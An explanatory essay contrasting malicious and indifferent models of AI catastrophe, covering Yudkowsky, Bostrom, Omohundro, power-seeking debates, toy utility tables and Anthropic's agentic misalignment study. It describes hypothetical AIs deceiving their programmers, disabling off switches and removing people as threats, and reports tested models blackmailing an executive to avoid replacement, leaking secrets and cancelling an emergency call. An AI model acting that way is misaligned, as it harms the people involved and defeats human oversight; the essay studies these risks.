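# Malice and indifference as models of how advanced AI could go wrong

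## What do the two models claim, and where did "the AI does not hate you" come from?

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use two models of how a powerful system might do great harm. In the malice model, the system hates people and sets out to hurt them. In the indifference model, it pursues a goal that has nothing to do with people and harms them roughly as a road builder harms whatever lives under the road. Most writers on AI safety hold the indifference model. Its best-known statement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". He worries, as the rest of the sentence explains, because people are made of atoms that the AI could use for something else. Which model is right affects what people should fear most and what developers should look for in a system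 before they release it.

### The hateful machine

The standard example of a machine that hates is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which the magazine *IF* published in March 1967. In the story, the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an underground computer to run a third world war. The American machine becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive for 109 years to torture. It half starves them, alters their bodies and minds, and stops them from killing themselves. After four of them die in a mercy killing, AM turns the last, the narrator Ted, into a soft blob without a mouth and distorts his sense of time to make his anguish worse. AM acts out of hatred, which it declares in a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*. Ellison traced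 the hatred to captivity, because AM's builders made it only for war and left it with enormous powers and almost no use for them. In *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (2013), he told Jensen Toperzer that AM was frustrated and trapped, and that it carried "all of man's flaws".

A short formula makes the difference between AM and an indifferent machine exact. Suppose that a system ranks the outcomes it could bring about by the value of

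G + w·H

where G measures how far an outcome achieves the system's own goal, H measures how well human beings fare in it, and w is the weight that the system gives to human welfare. Malice is a negative w. A malicious system values harm to people for its own sake, and it will give up some of G to get it. Indifference is w = 0, so that H drops out of the sum and the system neither seeks harm nor avoids it. Care is a positive w.

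Making as many paperclips as possible is the stock example of a goal that has nothing to do with people. Suppose a machine with this goal can choose among three plans. The numbers here are invented, and H = 0 stands for people's present welfare.

| | Leave people alone (G = 100, H = 0) | Torment them at some expense (G = 99, H = −10) | Build factories over their cities (G = 101, H = −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
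| Malice (w = −1) | 100 | 109 | 111 |
| Indifference (w = 0) | 100 | 99 | 101 |
| Care (w = 1) | 100 | 89 | 91 |

The malicious machine and the indifferent one both build over the cities. If that plan is unavailable, the malicious machine gives up a unit of its goal to torment people, while the indifferent one leaves them alone. Willingness to sacrifice part of its goal to cause harm therefore shows that a machine is malicious, and the amount of harm it does is a poor guide. A machine that cares about people must also care enough to change its plan. At w = 0.05, it scores the factories at 100.5 and still builds them. In this example, the weight must exceed 0.1 before people keep their cities.

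The formula simplifies a good deal. It combines everyone's welfare into one number, although a system could be malicious towards some people and caring towards others. A system with w = 0 can also still act against people on purpose if they stand in its way, because defeating them raises G. This is called instrumental hostility, which means acting against people to serve some other goal, without any wish to harm them.

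Even AM is a slightly muddled case. Ellison told Toperzer that he had given AM the character of a random universe that cares about nobody, which sounds like indifference. A little later he said that AM kept the five captives "for no greater purpose than to torment them". Only the second description is malice in the sense used here, because a machine with w = 0 would have had no reason to torment them.

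### The AI that takes a punch

The argument against expecting AI to hate people predates the sentence "the AI does not hate you". In the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how one might design an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. He warned throughout against anthropomorphism, the habit of assuming that any mind must work like a human one. His test case was revenge, in a section titled "Reinventing Retaliation". A person who is punched on the nose will punch back, or will have to make an effort not to, and Yudkowsky asked what an AI would do.

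A very young AI that was punched in the nose would notice only that something bad had happened to its nose. It would feel no adrenaline and would not clench its fists. It might then ask how to avoid a repeat, and look for a link in the chain of causes that it can change. Some unknown motive makes the attacker want to damage the AI, so the attacker decides to punch and sends a fist towards the place where the nose happens to be. An AI that knows nothing about minds would pick the one link that it understands and controls, the position of its nose, and resolve to stand somewhere else next time.

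An AI that can model human intentions would see that moving its nose out of the way will fail, because the attacker will redirect the punch. It could still block the punch, keep the attacker from deciding to throw it, or change the motive behind that decision. Yudkowsky imagined it politely asking the attacker to stop valuing the outcome in which an AI gets punched.

Hitting back is a much stranger idea than any of these. By itself, a punch only injures a person, and the AI has no reason to want that. Yudkowsky compared hitting back to hearing a fire alarm and changing one's shirt.

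To arrive at the idea unaided, the AI would first need the concept of an attack on *itself*, which he argued is less obvious than it seems. Suppose a man who hates the city's traffic-control AI pulls out one gigabyte of its memory. The AI needs at least 512 gigabytes to model congestion, so it registers a conflict with one of its goals. But it has no obvious reason to conclude that the man was aiming at the AI rather than at the memory chips or the flow of traffic. Humans draw a line around the self and treat everything inside it as a single target because natural selection worked mainly on individuals. A machine might sort the world differently. It would have to discover, perhaps from playing chess, that two parties can be opponents, each with a reason to prevent what the other wants.

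That still gives the AI no reason to strike. One possible reason comes from Tit for Tat, a strategy in game theory that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for Tat works only if some of the other players change their behaviour in response, so the AI also needs to know that people hit less often when they expect to be hit. It then has to weigh this benefit against how a crowd would react to seeing a machine punch a person. Yudkowsky thought the blow would usually be far more trouble than it was worth.

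Humans retaliate without doing this calculation. The urge to retaliate evolved long before general intelligence, and brain cells, which fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, were too slow to work out the answer afresh each time. For a young AI, Yudkowsky concluded, "retaliation is just another subgoal". A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is one that a system pursues only as a means to something else. A terminal goal, which he called a supergoal, is one it pursues for its own sake. In the formula, the AI retaliates if doing so raises G, and w stays at zero.

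He reported that people kept objecting that if retaliation is useful, the AI will rewrite itself to retaliate automatically. He answered that the AI would gain perhaps a millisecond but would start hitting people even when this damaged its other goals, which is a bad trade by the standard of those goals. This answer seems right for a drive that an AI considers installing in itself, but it doesn't apply to a drive that someone else's training procedure installs.

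The whole argument rests on Yudkowsky's premise that vengefulness is a complex adaptation, which natural selection built in humans and which would not appear in source code by accident. He noticed a gap in this argument, which is that an AI advanced enough to matter would have read the archives of the internet and found thousands or even millions of hints that humans punch back. In a footnote he called it "a genuine possibility" that a fairly stupid AI would copy the punch from its memory of human literature, though he added that the same AI might instead try to strangle the attacker or burst into tears. This was an aside in 2001, but it has become a serious objection now that developers train language models on human writing. We can't determine from an argument about blank slates whether such a model picks up human motives along with the knowledge of them.

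Yudkowsky's conclusion at the time was partly hopeful. He thought the absence of inborn human drives was among the few reasons a friendly AI was possible at all, since its designers would have no resentment or selfishness to suppress. Another footnote, about the traffic controller, gives a darker reading and contains the full indifference model, five years before the slogan. If the controller's programmers tell it only that congestion is bad, it might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. It would be an ordinary traffic controller that had never considered that running people over is bad, not a fanatic that ranks traffic above human life.

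### The sentence in its paragraph

The slogan first appeared in Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter dated 31 August 2006 for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. People nearly always quote the sentence without the condition that the surrounding paragraph adds.

The paragraph comes at the end of a scenario in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and has worked out how proteins fold. It orders proteins from laboratories, uses them to build simple molecular machines, and uses those to build better ones that copy themselves. About a week later, it can remake the physical world at its own, much faster pace. He admitted that he had only made the scenario up, and suggested that a cleverer mind would find a better route.

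An AI with such means, he went on, "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would be fatal for people unless it chose the new arrangement specifically for its effect on living things. The remark about hate, love and atoms comes only after this argument, and is followed by a warning that the AI will have won before a human being can finish thinking that something should be done.

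So the original claim requires that the system give human welfare no weight and that its power extend to everything, including human bodies. The second condition also explains why the robot armies and the blackmail are missing, since those are used against opponents who can resist. An equally indifferent system with less power might need them, and its behavior would then look much like enmity to its victims.

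Stephen Hawking gave the idea its most popular form in October 2015, when he answered readers' questions on Reddit. Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher had written that students kept bringing up *The Terminator*, and that the press made Hawking sound as if he believed in "evil AI". Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He said that hardly anyone steps on ants out of hatred, but a person in charge of a hydroelectric project will flood an anthill that lies in the valley.

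The dam builder has no use for the ants, which live where the water will go, whereas Yudkowsky's AI has a use for people's atoms. In both cases w is zero. But dams leave most of the world's ants unharmed, so the comparison does not imply extinction without the extra premise about reach.

One can also use the ants to argue for the opposite forecast. World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025) imagines a superintelligent machine that is expressly unlike AM, regards people as a mild annoyance at worst, and wants nothing to do with them. That machine also has w = 0. It differs from Hawking's dam builder in whether its projects need the place where people live or the things they use. Hawking thought such a machine's projects would, because survival and resources help with almost any goal, an argument known as instrumental convergence. *But why would the AI kill us*, an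 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the same doubt, that an indifferent AI might let people live because it has no reason to kill them. It answers by quoting Yudkowsky's sentence and pointing to the energy in the biosphere.

### Three claims in one slogan

Someone who repeats that the AI does not hate you may mean any of three things, and they need quite different evidence.

The most modest version of the claim is that catastrophe does not require malice. Yudkowsky stated only this version in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes him as saying that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you" (Caplan 2016). One coherent example, such as the traffic controller, is enough to establish it. This version implies nothing about how common malice will be. Even if half of all advanced systems turned out to be spiteful, the other half could still kill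 people without spite.

A bolder claim is that malice is unlikely, meaning that few or none of the systems developers actually build will have a negative w. The main argument for this forecast is the punched AI. Susana Martinez-Conde, the neuroscientist who wrote the Scientific American piece on Ellison's story, also suspects that a conscious machine would not "feel like" doing anything, including wiping out humanity, unless somebody had programmed emotions into it. Her doubt applies to hatred as a feeling, but malice as defined here requires only a negative w, which can arise in ways unrelated to emotion.

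The forecast also depends on how the system was trained. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, mentions that AI agents could acquire vengeful motives from selection pressures like those that produced such motives in humans. Yudkowsky's argument from evolution allows for this. If vengefulness comes from a history of competition among individuals, a machine without that history should lack it, but one with a similar history might well have it. The forecast is therefore only as reliable as our knowledge of the training process, and it could be wrong even if the modest claim is true.

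Yudkowsky, Hawking and the psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about AI catastrophe, have all said that people who expect malice from AI are being anthropomorphic. In Pinker's view, AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", when despots and serial killers are really the product of natural selection in one species of primate. Pinker takes comfort from this and Yudkowsky does not, which suggests that explaining why people expect malice tells us very little by itself about whether AI is dangerous.

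Calling the belief projection does not show that it is false, since people can be right for bad reasons. Ellison's narrator speaks of an innate loathing that all machines have for their makers, which is a clear case of projection. But Ellison's own explanation was that human builders had passed their flaws on to AM. Whether this could happen in a real system is a factual question that the charge of projection does not answer.

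### Suffering risks

Yudkowsky's sentence is about death, but some researchers worry mainly about outcomes in which, as in Ellison's story, the victims would welcome death. They call these suffering risks, or s-risks. DiGiovanni uses the definition from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who wrote in 2016 of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". That means far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far, so AM's torture of five prisoners would fall well short of the definition.

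DiGiovanni also adopts Tobias Baumann's 2018 division of s-risks into three kinds. Incidental s-risks are unintended consequences of pursuing some large goal. A civilisation might, for instance, run detailed simulations of evolution or exploit vast numbers of digital minds for computation without considering whether the simulated creatures or digital minds suffer. Agential s-risks involve intentional harm, as when a cruel or vengeful agent gains control of powerful technology. Natural s-risks come from processes that no agent started. Wild animal suffering, for example, could continue on a far larger scale if future civilisations did not make reducing it a priority.

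These kinds only partly match the two models. Agential risks roughly correspond to malice and incidental ones to indifference, but an AI might create suffering deliberately because the suffering is useful to it. DiGiovanni points out that such a system would be willing to cause an s-risk without "wanting" to. Its harm is intentional even though its w is zero. Natural s-risks also involve indifference, but it is the passive indifference of those who could have stepped in and did not.

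Indifference can cause a great deal of suffering. DiGiovanni's example is factory farming, which plausibly accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and the annual number had reached about 70 billion by 2020. Hardly anyone involved hates the animals. If H stands for animal welfare, the industry behaves much like a system with w close to zero and a goal of cheap meat. DiGiovanni still considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Scenarios with astronomical numbers of digital victims also depend on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

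## Why would a system that does not care about people harm them?

The meat industry harms animals in factory farms because it has a use for them. A machine that makes paperclips has no obvious use for people, so the prediction that it would harm them needs an argument. The usual argument has four premises.

1. **Orthogonality.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal.
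2. **No term for people.** The system's goal gives human welfare no weight (w = 0).
3. **Instrumental convergence.** Very different terminal goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as resources and self-preservation.
4. **Great capability.** The system can get what it is after even if people try to stop it.

A system that fits this description will take what people need whenever doing so helps it reach its goal, and people won't be able to stop it.

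### What each premise adds

The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a clever machine would not necessarily know better than to harm people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind can use that skill to cure diseases or to count grains of sand, and the skill itself favours neither goal. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

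Bostrom's defence does not depend on whether moral facts exist. He borrowed an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan very well. A machine could likewise plan very well while lacking whatever it needs to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. If Bostrom is wrong, and great intelligence brings concern for people, the argument fails for the systems that people fear most. It would still apply to less intelligent systems, but those are easier to stop.

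Orthogonality only concerns which minds are possible. It gives no reason to think that any particular system will have w = 0, so the argument needs that as a separate premise. Whether most goals leave people out is disputed.

Instrumental convergence explains how a machine with a harmless-sounding goal can still be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

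Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The chess robot likewise guards its off switch without needing an inner urge to do so.

Even a modest goal can create unlimited demand for resources. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the machine values and it has no better use for the resources, it never has a reason to stop. If instrumental convergence failed, and the machine switched itself off after the 32nd paperclip, its indifference to people would hardly matter.

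One of Omohundro's exceptions, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is that an agent in a conflict might add a desire for retribution to its own goals and show its opponent that it had done so, because a commitment to retaliate even when doing so harms the agent deters attack. Deterrence is a much better reason to make retaliation automatic than saving a millisecond, the reason Yudkowsky dismissed in 2001. It could turn an agent that is indifferent to others (w = 0) into one that wants to harm whoever attacks it (negative w).

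Whether an indifferent system looks dangerous depends on how capable it is. Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as it expects to get more digits that way. If new opportunities lead it to expect more digits from destroying them, he wrote, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal would be the same.

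### Three routes to harm

An indifferent system could harm people by using the resources they need or the matter in their bodies, by ruining their surroundings with the by-products of its work, or by removing them because they might interfere. Bostrom mentioned the first and last of these in a footnote, writing that human beings might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources".

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began his case in *But why would the AI kill us* with the energy stored in living things. He recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he admitted that he had not done the calculation for years. People often object that an AI could leave Earth alone because space holds far more energy and matter. Soares replied that it could mine the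 asteroids and burn the forests too, provided that the forests yielded more energy than it spent on collecting them. And if it enclosed the sun to capture its light, Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for anything on it.

A commenter on *but why would the ai kill us* guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. An AI that gave no weight at all to people's welfare would have reason to kill them even for a trillionth, if doing so used fewer resources than it gained. But the resource argument is fragile, because a slight concern for people or a small drawback to killing them would cancel so small a gain.

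The same commenter expected an AI that develops industry as fast as possible to wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. Waste heat is one way this could happen. Nearly all the energy that factories use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space, and the rate at which it radiates heat rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If factories released half as much heat as Earth now absorbs from the sun, the planet would settle at an absolute temperature roughly 11 per cent higher, or about 30°C warmer. Releasing that much heat would take thousands of times the energy that humanity uses today. Toxic waste or a change in the atmosphere could do the damage with far less industry.

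Removal is hostility as a means to an end, and unlike the other routes it requires the system to pay attention to people. Soares argued that a superintelligence would have reason to remove people because, having just built it, they could build another that might be a serious rival. He thought killing everyone would be easier than monitoring everyone well enough to prevent this. That seems less certain than the rest of his case, because building advanced AI takes rare chips and enormous data centres, which a machine could destroy without killing everybody.

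### What the paperclip maximizer would do first

Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximizer in 2003. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. The machine starts with roughly human intelligence, and at first it collects paperclips, earns money to buy more, or begins to manufacture them. It also makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more paperclips. Eventually it converts the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

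At first, people are more useful to the machine alive than dead, because they run the power stations and sell it materials such as wire. They can also switch it off. In his exchange with Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky said that such a machine would persuade its programmers that it was friendly, hide its real thoughts from them, and give no sign of its aims until it was nearly certain of winning.

Once a machine built to make paperclips could defeat humanity, its main reason to kill people would probably be to remove a threat. It would gain little from their bodies. A person contains about four grams of iron, enough for around four paperclips, and the iron in everyone alive equals about ten minutes of world steel production. But if people shut the machine down or built a rival with a different goal, it might lose nearly all the paperclips it would ever have made. Even a small chance of that outweighs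 anything it could extract from human bodies.

This order depends on people still being dangerous to the AI. The AI in Yudkowsky's original scenario is too powerful for people to threaten, so it gains little by removing them, and they would die instead when it used their land or spoiled their air. The slogan about atoms is a rather misleading summary of the argument, because human bodies are the least valuable thing at stake on any of the three routes.

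Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with a large online supplement. Their version centres on resource use. According to the supplement's page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, the most likely outcome of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit ..." and wipes out humanity in the process. On another page, *Resources for Chapter 5*, they respond to the hope that an AI would keep people around because they are useful. They argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. This fills a gap in the four premises, because a machine with w = 0 would still keep people if they were worth more to it than the resources they used.

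A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven and listed three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first bears on whether w will be zero, and the second bears on capability. None of them casts doubt on the claim that an indifferent and very powerful system would harm people.

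### Caplan accepts the logic and rejects the worry

Caplan disagrees on similar grounds. In 2016 Yudkowsky challenged him to say which of four claims he denied, and Caplan replied to each. He agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice". He also agreed with instrumental convergence, including the example of a paperclip maximizer that would use people's atoms. He rejected the claim that AI might gain capability very rapidly or pull far ahead of people, and sided with the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated that question with Yudkowsky.

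Caplan also denied that the other three claims would make unfriendly AI a critical problem. He wrote that no creature or group is automatically nice, and that humanity certainly isn't. He thought the conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that premise plausible only because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose, and this frightened him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

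In the comments, one reader pointed out that if Caplan accepts instrumental convergence, developers could make a dangerous AI by accident, without any malevolent government. Another explained why humans are a poor comparison. People are nice to members of their own group largely because they depend on one another, and an AI that did not depend on people would lack this reason to be nice. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximizer smarter than people would be safe, or that nobody would build one.

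Caplan's calm depends largely on assumptions about how capable AI systems will become. If they stay roughly as clever as people, a paperclip maximizer is one more selfish party that others can police. Speed matters less than Caplan's answer suggests, because a machine that becomes overwhelmingly powerful over thirty years has the same motives as one that does so in a week. A slow rise does give people more chances to notice that the system gives no weight to human welfare (w = 0) and correct it.

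### Would it really seek that much power?

Philosophers have recently been more critical of the premise that Caplan readily accepted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that writers often conflate. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe depends on, is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

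He then examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with five states and stay forever in the one it likes best. If six different values are shuffled among shutdown and the five other states, shutdown gets the highest value in one sixth of the possible arrangements, so a patient agent with randomly shuffled values will usually prefer to keep running.

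In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same counting argument now implies that most agents will choose to count sheep forever. So either developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do. He suspects the latter, because an agent's values come from its training and learning rather than being assigned at random.

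The bank example weakens the indifference model less than it first appears to. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of scruples. A system with w = 0 might still respect a rule against theft or dislike power for its own sake, but it lacks the most important scruple, concern for the people it would disempower. Defenders of the model therefore need to justify the premise that the goal has no term for people, more than the claim of convergence.

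Thorstad doubts that premise for language models. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused, saying that the goal was to save lives. The answer shows that the model can recognise what its users would want, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when nobody has asked it about the ethics of its plan.

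The best defence of convergence itself is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which replies to an earlier paper by Thorstad, among others. Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility, which means it gives each outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and picks the action with the highest total. He draws the numbers at random to represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals. In his sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that when two positions can be ranked by power, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the less powerful one.

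Different kinds of power often can't be ranked as greater or lesser. An agent that finds almost every outcome satisfactory wants the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that finds almost none satisfactory wants the power to bring about the few good ones. The difficulty fades as an agent nears absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will, because no expected-utility maximiser ranks any other position above it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power and rather little about agents with many rivals. Great capability therefore makes a takeover both possible and more attractive.

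Tarsney does not claim that real systems have random goals. He adds that one party can have power without taking it from others. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when the parties want different things and won't give way, and people presumably wouldn't give up their farmland.

### From ideal maximisers to trained systems

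Much of this reasoning concerns ideal agents. Omohundro expected real systems to turn themselves into expected-utility maximisers, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ending up anywhere better. Bostrom thought the pressure to become consistent was weaker, since an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone able to exploit them. Tarsney is also sceptical of this pressure, although his own proofs assume a maximiser.

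The premises do not apply equally well to trained systems. Orthogonality applies, but it does not determine which goals training will produce. Capability involves no idealisation and is measurable. Whether w is zero depends on the training, and developers of language models try to make their systems considerate, which is the kind of explicit counteraction that Omohundro allowed for. Convergence carries over least well. As Tarsney notes, language models are not especially agentic on their own, though developers build them into programs that plan and act. A program with a long task has some reason to keep running and to gather what it needs, but only a maximiser would have reason to check its 32 paperclips for ever.

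A system can do great harm without being a maximizer. Engineers who flood a valley drown the ants there, though they aren't maximizing anything. Harm from resource use and by-products requires only large projects and little concern for whoever is in the way, so the argument that AI could cause it still applies fairly well to trained systems. Removing people before they can interfere, which is probably the paperclip maximizer's first move, requires long-range planning around a stable goal, so that risk depends much more on how closely a trained system resembles an ideal maximizer.

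## When does indifferent pursuit of a goal become indistinguishable from hatred?

If a machine removes people because they might interfere with it, they will probably think it hates them. It may deceive them, cut off their supplies and strike first, even with w = 0. This is instrumental hostility, which arises when the machine can expect to achieve less of its goal if people succeed.

Suppose that the paperclip machine will make 100 million paperclips if it keeps running and none if people switch it off. If they succeed with probability p, it can expect to make 100 × (1 − p) million. It loses an expected million paperclips for each percentage point that people add to p and gains a million for each point that it takes away. The contest over the switch is zero-sum, meaning that whatever helps one side hurts the other equally. The machine therefore has reason to hide its plans and disable the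 switch, as an enemy would. A rival machine that wants the same steel creates a similar contest.

The contest is zero-sum only locally. A fight that destroyed the power station would leave both the machine and the people worse off, so both might do better with an agreement.

People who defend the slogan "the AI does not hate you" sometimes compare an indifferent AI to a hurricane, which flattens houses without hating anyone inside. The comparison suits harm from resource use and by-products, but it suits a contest less well, because a hurricane does not search for weak points. Engineers who try to confine an AI to a sealed computer have to assume that it will look for a way out. That assumption is compatible with the slogan, even if the slogan might seem like bad advice for them, because the slogan is about what the AI wants for its own sake and the assumption is about what the AI will do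 to get it. A chess player likewise assumes that the opponent will exploit every mistake, without needing a theory about whether the opponent hates anyone.

### Where each system stops

An indifferent machine and a malicious one differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a machine can attack, in turn, six groups of engineers who might switch it off. Each attack lowers human welfare, H, by 1. It also helps the machine's goal, G, by removing a possible source of interference, but uses resources the machine could have used for G. In this invented example, the gain shrinks with each attack because the machine starts with the most dangerous group, and the resources needed increase because later groups are harder to reach.

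| Attack | Gain in G | Cost in G | Net value if indifferent (w = 0) | Net value if malicious (w = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 (last attack) | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 1 (last attack) |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | −5 | −1 |

The indifferent machine stops after the third attack because it would lose more from the fourth than it would gain. The malicious machine counts each unit of harm as worth 4 in itself, so it carries on through the fifth attack, which does nothing for its goal. Its last two attacks leave it 4 units of G worse off than if it had stopped after the third. In general, the indifferent machine stops when the gain from further harm falls below the loss, while the malicious one continues until the gain plus the size of w falls below the loss.

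Both machines launch the first three attacks, so an observer who saw only those couldn't tell them apart. Indifference is indistinguishable from hatred as long as each further harm helps the machine's goal more than it hinders it. For a machine with as much to lose as the paperclip maximizer, that may remain true until nobody is left, and it will then have killed as many people as a hateful one would.

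### Price, surrender and harmless victims

The example suggests three things to look for. One is how a system responds when harm carries a larger penalty. If guards add a penalty of 2 to every attack, the indifferent machine stops after two attacks and the malicious one after four. Both respond to the penalty, so a response does not by itself rule out malice. Harm that brings the system no other benefit does distinguish them, because any penalty will stop the indifferent machine, while the malicious one will accept a penalty of up to 4.

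Surrender distinguishes the two machines more clearly. Suppose the engineers hand over the switch and the machine can verify that they will never build another. Every number in the gain column drops to zero, so the indifferent machine has no reason to launch even the first attack, while the malicious one still launches five. A refusal to accept surrender is weaker evidence of malice, because an indifferent machine might doubt that people will keep their word, or might want the land they live on. A malicious machine could also accept a deal for a while to gain strength.

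A final sign of hatred is an interest in people who pose no threat and own nothing useful. A hateful machine would hunt down the inhabitants of a remote island, while an indifferent one would not, although its waste heat might kill them. AM, with its five helpless prisoners, is the extreme case. An observer still has to check for hidden benefits, because a machine might hurt bystanders to frighten someone else, as could happen when AI systems threaten one another.

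### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed language models in simulated conflicts with their employers. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the title refers to models that "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals". This behavior is close to instrumental hostility.

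The law professor Salib (2025) describes the main scenario in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. A model works as an email agent for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the company's emails it learns that an executive called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a news summary of the study, other emails reveal that the company is adopting a more global outlook, which conflicts with the model's goal. The researchers also discouraged milder responses by telling the model that the decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

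All 16 models tested blackmailed Kyle at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

In a second scenario, a competitor asked the model for confidential plans that would advance its assigned goal. The researchers made clear that the model would not be replaced for refusing and that leaking would not improve its standing. Salib reports that every model leaked the plans, at rates ranging from 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 per cent for several others. In a third scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. On average, the models cancelled it about 60 per cent of the time, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

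The control runs are the most useful evidence for telling hatred from indifference. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models neither blackmailed nor leaked, except for Llama 4 Maverick, which leaked once in a hundred samples. A model that wanted Kyle to suffer would still have had that motive in those runs. The blackmail was also conditional. In one email that Salib quotes, Claude told Kyle, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." A sender who valued Kyle's humiliation for its own sake would have less reason to offer him a way out.

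The simple instrumental account fits less well with the finding that harmful behaviour remained common in some versions where the researchers gave the model no explicit goal and said that its replacement would have exactly the same goals as it did. If the successor would do the same work at least as well, blackmail does not advance that work. Several possible explanations do not require malice. In one such run, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it could not verify Kyle's assurance about the new model, and this doubt would restore an instrumental motive. A model might also value its own survival as an end, or merely act out the part of a threatened machine.

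Salib argues that the models' behaviour resembles what lawyers call *mens rea*, a guilty mind, though he doesn't claim that they have real intentions or experiences. GPT-4.5, for instance, reasoned that using Kyle's personal situation was its best strategic move, and then drafted the threat. Intent in this sense doesn't require hatred. A contract killer intends the victim's death but may be indifferent to the victim, and might let them live if someone paid more.

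### Motive, confusion or a part in a play?

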